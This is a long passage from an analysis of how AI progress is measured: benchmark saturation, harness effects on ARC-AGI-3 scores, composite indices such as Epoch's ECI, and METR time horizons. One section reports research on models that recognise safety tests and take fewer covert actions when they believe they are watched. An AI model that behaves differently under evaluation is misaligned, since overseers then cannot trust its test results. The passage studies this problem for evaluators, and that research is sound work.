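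A benchmark can produce a false acceleration as well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On a standard S-shaped curve, equal steps in ability give scores of 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress would seem to speed up in the first half of this series and slow down in the second, although ability rose at a constant rate. This can happen even when the scores are accurate, because a percentage point near the bottom or top of the scale reflects a larger gain in ability than one in the middle. Composite indices try to correct for this.

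It's less clear how many benchmarks are saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better model could still pull ahead.

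Their saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error. It then converts the result, R, to a number between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the number of items were the square root of the real number. If the best model scores 90% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.79 with the square root, which is high, but about 0.0005 with all 1,000 items, which is in the lowest category. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

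### Changes in elicitation

To test a model on an interactive task, an evaluator needs a harness, software that passes information between the model and the test and determines what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's results on the same private games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

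| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than the Standard harness with maximum effort, and it was cheaper at every effort level.

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, a technology news site that had itself published the comparison, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, not 92. The other 37 points come from changing the harness.

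An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. The Provider Adapter added 37 points to Astra's best score but 80 points to its score at low effort. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that similar changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points.

Progress looks too fast when newer models get better elicitation, but it could also look too slow if the harness never changes. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, but the official harness used to test Sol discarded that reasoning after every move. If each new generation relied more on a feature the harness lacks, the scores would understate each generation's ability by more than the last.

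### Whether better elicitation is real progress

One could object that none of this is error. If a new harness lets a model solve more games, AI can do more than before, and a measure of progress should include that.

Whether to count improvements in the harness depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and another to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. An evaluator estimating what a user or an attacker can now do should count improvements in the harness. To find out whether developers are training better models, the evaluator should keep the harness the same, or at least measure its contribution separately.

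But the comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% is wrong on either view. Sol's improvement came from two settings that OpenAI says it used in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. People using Sol there already had the better set-up when Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark, so that score understated what they could do with it. A trend in what users can do should count an improvement in elicitation from the date it became available to them. Counting it from the date the evaluator adopted it moves older progress into the newest period and overstates the recent rate.

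### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If its successor recognises 60% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 4%, even though behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

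Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this result, along with newer work suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely on tests even if they never mention being tested.

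That is a problem for evaluators, who usually track awareness by counting how often a model mentions it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such mentions with signals inside six open models. In every model, the signals at some point in its processing distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But only 0.2% to 6.1% of the models' outputs showed any sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones. A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell it is being tested.

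Heidari and colleagues also compared Olmo3-32B at different stages of training. The share of outputs with signs of awareness rose from 0.9% before the later stages to 6.1% after the last one. Nearly all the signs were weak or ambiguous, and a smaller version of the model peaked earlier, at 3.7%. The rise hints that more heavily trained models may notice tests more often, but it doesn't show how awareness has changed across successive frontier models. According to a 2026 Anthropic document that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

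*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. A model may suspect that an unusual, high-stakes task is a test, but it would probably suspect the same if a real user gave it that task, so the evaluation could still predict its behaviour. Clues that exist only in the test environment, such as implausible files, are more likely to distort the result. Evaluators can look for them by comparing how often the model suspects a test on similar tasks in evaluation and in real use.

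### Remedies and their limits

**Hidden items.** Keeping test items private is the obvious protection against leakage, since developers can't train on items they have never seen. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that privacy alone is not enough. But their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. They also measured saturation by how closely the top scores bunch together, which can happen because models have really mastered a task, so the result is weak evidence about leakage.

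Hidden items have other weaknesses. They don't prevent training for the format, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Most FrontierMath problems are private, and 42% of them needed correction or removal. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Information can also leak through the scores, as *BAITBENCH* notes. A developer who tests 50 versions of a model on the same hidden items and keeps the best one has partly fitted the model to those items without seeing any of them.

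Re-running an old model with the new set-up helps separate the effect of the set-up from that of the model. Suppose an old model scored 30% with an old set-up and a new model scores 55% with a new one. If the old model scores 42% with the new set-up, then 12 of the 25 points come from the set-up and 13 from the model. Epoch AI did something similar after correcting FrontierMath, when it added scores on the new version for a selection of earlier models.

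For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean running Sol with the Provider Adapter on the private games. Its 38.3% on the public games is only a rough substitute, since Sol did better on the public games than on the private ones with the official harness. That score suggests a gain of at least 60 points from Sol to Astra with the Provider Adapter, which is much closer to the 55 points with the Standard harness than to the 92 in the headlines.

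Re-running can be expensive; the runs in the table cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each. Once a developer withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can test it. Re-running also doesn't correct for leakage, since the test items may have been in the new model's training data but not in the old one's.

**Evaluators can give every model the same preparation before a test.** This removes the advantage of models that have already had such practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for a test with altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban and athletes everywhere took up. But evaluators need enough access to train the models, which they often lack for frontier systems. The adjusted score also reflects what a model can do after more training rather than what the released version does.

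An evaluator who replaces most of a benchmark can keep some items constant as **anchor items**. If a new model scores 5 points lower on the new edition than its predecessor did on the old one, but 8 points higher on the shared items, the new edition is probably harder and the model better. Anchor items can also reveal leakage. If scores rise faster on old items than on new ones of the same difficulty, the difference is an estimate of how much leakage has raised scores. However, it is hard to confirm that two sets of items are equally difficult. Anchor items also stay in use the longest, so they have the most time to leak and to become too easy.

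**Several set-ups.** ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* covers both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, so readers can compare scores from the same set-up. If the trend is similar under both, the choice of harness probably didn't cause it. Agreement between the two doesn't rule out errors they share, such as leaked or faulty test items. The harness labels help only if people repeat them along with the scores.

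## Combining benchmarks into one index

A composite index gives each model one number, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks saturate quickly, so tracking progress over several years takes several of them. Using many also limits the effect of a fault in any one. But whoever builds the index has to decide how much a gain on one benchmark counts relative to a gain on another, and that decision can determine whether the index rises or falls.

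### Means and ranks

Suppose an older model scores 10% on one benchmark and 90% on another, and a newer model scores 30% and 66%. The newer model gains 20 points on the first and loses 24 on the second, so the arithmetic mean falls from 50 to 48. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, rises from 30 to about 44.5. The geometric mean depends on ratios, and tripling one score outweighs losing about a quarter of the other.

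The geometric mean also ranks the two models differently if the evaluator counts failures instead of successes. The older model's failure rates are 90% and 10%, and the newer model's are 70% and 34%. The geometric mean of the failure rates rises from 30% to about 49%, which makes the newer model look worse.

| Rule | Older model | Newer model | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of scores | 50 | 48 | Older |
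| Geometric mean of scores | 30 | 44.5 | Newer |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 30 | 48.8 | Older |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |

The arithmetic mean avoids this problem, but it gives a one-point gain the same weight on every benchmark and at every score level. The geometric mean treats a rise from 1% to 2% as equal to a rise from 40% to 80%, and a single score of zero makes the whole index zero.

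Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for averaging normalized results, which are results divided by those of a reference system. Suppose model A scores 20% and 80% on two benchmarks, and model B scores 40% on both. Divided by A's scores, B's results are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so B looks 25% better than A. Divided by B's scores, A's results are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% better than B. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. This is a good reason to use the geometric mean for ratios, but not necessarily for plain percentages, which involve no reference system.

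Average rank uses only the order of the models on each benchmark, so it doesn't require deciding how much a point on each benchmark should count. But the order of two models can then depend on a third. In the first example, the older and newer models tie because each ranks first on one benchmark and second on the other. If the evaluator adds a model that scores 20% and 50%, it ranks between them on the first benchmark and last on the second. The newer model then has the better average rank, 1.5 against 2. If the added model scores 5% and 80% instead, the older model has the better average rank by the same margin.

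If one of the two models were better on both benchmarks, adding a third could not reverse their order. With average ranks, a new model can therefore reverse the order of two others only when the benchmarks rank those two differently, which is more likely when an evaluator adds benchmarks to cover more varied skills. Ranks also don't measure the rate of progress, because the best model ranks first however far ahead it is.

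### When the set of benchmarks changes

An index that runs for years has to replace saturated benchmarks, and simple averages from before and after a replacement aren't comparable. Suppose one year's best model scores 80% and 40% on two benchmarks, an average of 60%, and the next year's best model scores 90% and 55%, an average of 72.5%. The evaluator then replaces the first benchmark with a much harder one. The third year's best model scores 10% on the new benchmark and 65% on the remaining one, so the average drops to 37.5% even though the model is better than its predecessor.

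Economists face the same problem when the goods in a price index change, and they solve it by linking the old and new series. Here the evaluator would run the second year's model on the new benchmark. If it scores 5%, its average on the new pair is 30, and the third year's model averages 7.5 points higher. Adding that gain to 72.5 gives an index of 80.

Linking removes the false drop, but a point on the new benchmark may still represent a different gain in ability from a point on the old one. The yearly gain has fallen from 12.5 points to 7.5, but this could be because the new benchmark is so hard that even a large improvement in ability adds only a few points. To correct for that, the evaluator needs an estimate of how hard each benchmark is.

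Missing scores are another obstacle. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. If each model's index were the average of its available scores, a developer could raise a model's index by skipping the hard tests.

### A latent ability scale

Ho and colleagues deal with both problems by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. The method is close to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

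score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

The slope, α_b, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Near a score of 50%, an increase of 0.1 in capability adds about 2.5 points if the slope is 1 and about 5 points if it is 2. A benchmark whose items are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the others.

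On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has 2.65. The predicted gain in score between them depends heavily on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (high) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, difficulty 0 | 83.2% | 93.4% | 10.2 points |
| Slope 2, difficulty 2 | 31.0% | 78.6% | 47.6 points |

An average of raw scores would count the second gain almost five times as heavily as the first, even though both are improvements of 1.05 units on the latent scale.

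The scale can also place models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and two models take both it and a hard one. The first scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, and the second scores 88% and 50%. Their easy scores imply capabilities of about 1 and 2. The hard benchmark must then have a difficulty of 2, because the model with a capability of 2 scored 50% on it, and a slope of 2, because the model one unit weaker scored 12%. If a third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, its capability is 3, and its expected score on the easy benchmark is 95%.

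Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues use least squares to look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between observed and predicted scores. The search starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a small penalty discourages extreme values. They leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure that the benchmarks overlap enough.

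The fit uses no release dates or data on training compute, so any upward trend in capability comes from the scores and not from an assumption that newer or larger models are better. Among models that set a new record, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The yearly rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5.

### What the scores leave undetermined

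Many different sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes predict the same scores. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. For example, a slope of 2 with a difference of 1 gives the same score as a slope of 1 with a difference of 2.

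Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. Ho and colleagues remove it by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, an older test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The difficulty sets the zero point of the scale, and the slope sets the size of a unit. They report that choosing a different anchor benchmark changes the estimates very little.

Since the zero point is arbitrary, scores of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4 don't mean that GPT-5 is about 1.7 times as capable. Differences between scores can be compared within the statistical model. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

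Even this comparison depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. Going from 95% to 99% takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 54% with the straight line, but about ten times as much with the S-shaped curve. The two versions should agree better when models have many scores in the middle of the range, but the data don't show which spacing is right near the ends.

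Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This matters for any claim about acceleration, such as Epoch AI's estimate that frontier progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. Users' impressions don't always match the spacing. In a version of the fit that includes models from before 2023, an early version of GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62 and GPT-5 has 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues say that many people were less impressed by it. They suggest that the many releases in between made the step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable.

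Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks on which every model still does badly. If all the scores are near zero, a very hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look the same. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The estimates should improve once models solve more of the items, but this may also change past values of the index.

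### How Epoch AI builds the public index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public index that Epoch AI updates as new scores arrive. It keeps the formula from Ho and colleagues' paper but uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian fit instead of least squares. The Bayesian fit gives a probability distribution for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model's ECI is the mean of its capability distribution, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with it.

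The new fit also treats errors differently. Least squares gives a 5-point miss the same importance everywhere. The Bayesian fit allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and expects less noise near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the standard deviation is 10 points at 50% and about 4.4 points at 95%.

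An estimate of capability from one benchmark alone is about 2.3 times as uncertain at a score of 95% as at 50%, because the score changes only about a fifth as much for a given change in capability, while the noise falls only to a little under half. Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with capability give precise estimates, but only over a narrow range. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

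Epoch AI adjusts some scores before fitting the model. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the results so that 25% becomes zero and 70% becomes 60%. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the lower tiers of the original FrontierMath. If the highest possible score is 57%, a score of 40% becomes about 70%. When a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions of a benchmark, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

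The correction for errors assumes that no model passes a faulty item. That may be reasonable when the official answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, but models passed some SWE-bench Pro tasks that reviewers considered broken. If this happens often, the rescaling makes those models look too capable.

A model may have many scores on the same benchmark because it was run at different levels of reasoning effort or hosted by different companies. Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The resulting ECI may not reflect the performance of any single set-up, because one may be best at mathematics and another at coding.

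Taking the highest score also favours models with more results to choose from. If five settings had the same true score and each result had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest result would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Real settings differ in quality and are tested on the same items, so the error is probably smaller. But if newer models tend to have results from more settings, this error grows over time and adds a little to the measured rate of progress.

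The benchmark results come from Epoch AI's own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports. The 14 developer-reported benchmarks are all existing ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and most are old enough to help place earlier models on the scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose which results to publish, and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

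A model needs at least four scores to enter the index. *Methodology* also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, a condition *Included benchmarks* doesn't mention. The stricter rule matters for a model tested only on very easy and very hard benchmarks, since its scores would reveal little about its ability.

### How precise the index is

Ho and colleagues' error bars show how far one model's capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. This is a measure of sensitivity, and it doesn't give a probability that the true value lies within the bar. The 90% intervals in the ECI are easier to interpret. Epoch AI lists these values for four models that set new records:

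| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. The intervals are 3 to 5 points wide, so each covers about two to four months of progress. They are narrow enough to show that o3 was more capable than o1 on this scale, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over o1 is much less certain.

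The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If luck had raised GPT-5's benchmark scores, the anchors would still be 20 points apart, but each point would represent a larger gain in ability. Later models would seem closer to GPT-5 than they are.

The intervals are also too narrow if a model's deviations from its expected scores are positively correlated across benchmarks. The formula treats them as independent, but a model that does better than expected on one coding benchmark will probably do so on others. With ten scores and a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of deviations, the variance of their average would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be if they were independent, so the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

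### Weights that nobody chose

Epoch AI's benchmark weights come from the slopes, the noise levels and the choice of benchmarks, and aren't set by hand. The choice of benchmarks can be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who splits one benchmark into two of similar difficulty. The original benchmark then counts about twice in the fit, even though the split adds no new information.

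Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 2 and its score on another implies 3. If both get equal weight, the estimate is 2.5. Splitting the second benchmark into two moves the estimate to about 2.67, because two of the three scores now imply 3.

The Bayesian fit should solve part of this problem. If the noise came only from the limited number of items, each half of the benchmark would be noisier than the whole, and the fit would give each half less weight. But when a model does unusually well because it specialises in that kind of task, both halves show the same advantage, and the fit counts it twice. Such deviations matter most on large benchmarks, where sampling error is small.

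Several benchmarks in the ECI's current set are closely related. Epoch AI lists the lower tiers of FrontierMath separately from the hardest one, and it includes two editions each of ARC-AGI and OSWorld, a test of computer use. These versions differ in difficulty, so they add more information than splitting one benchmark in two would, but they also give extra weight to the skills they share. The ECI now also includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the ECI and METR's results is no longer independent evidence.

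Ho and colleagues recommend using results on individual items, so that it wouldn't matter how the items are grouped into benchmarks. Such data are unavailable for many benchmarks. An item-level fit would also give a test with 10,000 questions far more influence than one with 50 difficult projects, unless the evaluator weighted them differently.

To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. No small group of benchmarks seems to be responsible for the upward trend, but the rate is less certain. This test also can't show how the results would change if the index included kinds of tasks that none of the benchmarks cover.

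The choice of models had a larger effect. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in those years, or the older models' values may be wrong.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers optimise for particular tests or publish only flattering results. They compared recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with those on which none had. On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the developer-reported benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is more than a fifth of a year's progress, not the sixth that Ho and colleagues give. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37 depending on the anchor benchmark, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily have missed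 a real effect of this size.

The set of benchmarks keeps changing, with 38 in Ho and colleagues' paper, 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* and 59 in *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI repeats the whole fit when it adds results, so a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores stay the same. The values used to measure a trend should therefore all come from the same edition of the index. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks and models, so its values aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's.

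### One ability or several

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so a model with a higher value should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say this is not literally true. They chose the assumption for its simplicity and wanted to see whether it would still give useful results.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind on tasks involving images.

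Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across the whole dataset using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. The second was of borderline significance compared with components from random data.

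Models score high on the second component if they do well on tasks that use tools or computers and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The pattern matches the errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, but both analyses use essentially the same data, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look more regular than they are and may exaggerate the first component.

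A strong first component doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind the scores, because benchmark scores would look much the same in two different worlds that Epoch AI describes. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

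In the deep world, a higher ECI is good evidence of improvement on tasks that no benchmark covers. In the contingent world, it shows improvement mainly on the tasks that developers work on, and skills they neglect might not improve. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the money developers spend on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. A new benchmark of an unusual skill could help decide between the two worlds, but outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for a model because they can't see its training data.

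Comparing models with people on a single scale is harder. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. One overall score each for people and models can't show that people do better than those models on one test and worse on the other.

A four-skill extension of the ECI, which includes groups of people as test-takers, gives each model and each human group separate scores for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weight for each skill. By the summer of 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge but still behind experts on abstract reasoning, a difference that a single index would hide.

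Measuring several skills instead of one requires much more data. With 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, a one-skill statistical model has to estimate 253 numbers from 1,324 scores. A four-skill model would have to estimate about 900. The four-skill extension did not settle on one answer until its builders assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert groups on every skill, and that a new release tends to improve on its predecessor. The second assumption is awkward in an index of progress because it builds some improvement into the results wherever scores are scarce. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs put the best AI models below the average person on abstract reasoning, and the other six put them above.

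One argument for a single index is that it predicts most scores well. In Ho and colleagues' cross-validation, the formula explained 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86), partly because it predicted that models do better on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Within individual benchmarks, the average R² was 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The mean squared error in the cross-validation implies a typical error of about 10 points, which is small compared with several years of progress but large compared with the gap between two rival models.

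The defenders can also point to the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for pairs from the same category (0.79). The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. That 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

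Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend on which models are compared. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve over time. If the standard deviation of the shared trend is three times that of each skill's own variation, the correlation between the skills is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models released within a few months of each other, the standard deviation of the trend might be only half that of each skill's own variation, which would make the correlation 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

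High correlations across many years therefore justify using one number to track progress over those years, but they give much weaker support for using it to choose between two models released in the same season or to infer how good a model is at a particular task.

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for comparing models within a field. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the versions for mathematics and software engineering, which keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's capability only from benchmarks in that field. A model could have a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, which would mean it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about four months of frontier progress. Because Epoch AI scales every field to the same overall level, readers can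 use these values to see whether one model is unusually good at mathematics for its general ability, but not whether AI models as a whole are better at mathematics than at software engineering.

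## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time that skilled people need to complete a task. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it may spend much less time on them.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and many forecasts of AI progress now rely on it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

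### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A program scores the results.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse METR's public data and report that a task typically had about four human attempts. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

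According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first test the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the software that gives it tools. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

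Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

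### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

If b is 2 per year, the horizon doubles twice a year, so the doubling time is six months. The release dates do not affect the horizon estimates.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting dates. The last two columns of the table show the yearly growth each doubling time implies and the horizon it projects one year ahead, starting from the 5.3 hours METR then estimated for Claude Opus 4.5.

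| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The starting date changes the projection by a factor of almost five. Fitting a line from 2019 will understate the current rate if progress has sped up since, but starting in 2024 leaves fewer models to fit. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024. The longest series also mixes two task suites, because METR didn't re-test the models from before 2023 on the new suite.

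### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The human time for a task doesn't change when new results come in, but the benchmark difficulties in the ECI can shift whenever Epoch AI adds scores. However, Epoch AI can combine dozens of benchmarks that have no human times, while METR can only use tasks whose human times it knows.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models by replacing log₂(t), where t is human time, with a flexible curve that could rise at varying rates but never fall. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 2-minute one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their statistical models also predicted held-out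 results better than METR's did.

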